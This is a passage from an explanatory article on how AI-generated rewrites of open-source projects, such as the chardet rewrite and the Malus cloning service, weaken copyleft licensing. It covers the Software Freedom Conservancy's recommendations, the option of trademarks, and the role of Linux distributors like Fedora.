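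Congress could give programs a short period of protection against automated cloning, as it did for chip layouts. But it would be hard to write a law that stopped Malus but not ArtCraft or future projects like Wine. Large software companies would also have far more influence over the wording than volunteers. One reader of Corbet's article expected the law in each country to depend on which well-funded group could get it clarified or changed.

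Corbet suggests that the death of copyleft could be part of achieving copyleft's real goal, the end of copyright. Without copyright, everyone could copy and share any program they obtained. But companies could still keep their source code secret, and nobody could use the GPL to make them publish it.

### The Conservancy's advice

The Software Freedom Conservancy has given developers the most detailed guidance. In June 2026, after four years of work, it published recommendations that its *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) describes as best practices, not requirements. According to the Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026), the committee that wrote them had concluded that AI bans alone were no longer a good strategy.

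A developer who blogs as liw summarises all 14 recommendations. According to one of them, code that an AI bases on a particular project it was given is a derived work, and the original licence applies. This fits the experiment in which agents rewrote six Python projects with full access to the code. It applies less clearly to Malus, whose coding agent is supposed to receive only a specification. Under *Altai*, a court would also ask whether any protected expression had survived, so the recommendation is a sensible precaution for developers but too simple as a statement of American law.

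The Conservancy also tells developers to put everything under copyleft. Linuxiac's *Software Freedom Conservancy Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Code* reports that the Conservancy considers this the safest option until courts settle the legal questions. liw mostly agrees but says few projects can afford to defend their licences, so the licences work mainly on people who would have followed them anyway.

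Copyleft also loses force when a project's own developers use AI. Youssuff Quips (2026) warns that AI-written code may have no copyright, so anyone could take those parts of a GPL project and put them in a closed product. Blanchard might not be able to restore effective copyleft to chardet even if he wanted to, because Claude wrote the new version. To keep their protection, copyleft projects would need people to write, or at least substantially rework, the parts that matter most. Following the Conservancy's advice to record which AI system a contributor used, and how, would help them show this.

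### Names and distributors

Some of the anger over chardet concerned the name. A norm against reusing a project's name for a disputed rewrite would be easy to follow. Ronacher suggests authors should rely on trademarks more than on licences and contracts. A trademark would stop someone from passing off a rewrite as the original, so users could decide whether to switch. But few small projects have registered one.

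The people who assemble versions of Linux can also refuse a rewrite. Ben Beasley, who packages chardet for the Linux version Fedora, told Fedora's legal mailing list that there was no rush to decide about chardet 7, because Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 "for quite a while" (Beasley, 2026). Beasley expected more such cases. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, raised the issue in the same week. In the mailing-list discussion *LLM based rewrites* (2026), Christian Brauner cited Ayrey and Nolan's talk and asked whether the Linux Foundation was monitoring AI rewrites.

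Distributors like Fedora can put significant pressure on someone who publishes a rewrite, because many users get their software from distributors. But they have no influence over a clone that a company buys from Malus and runs on its own servers.
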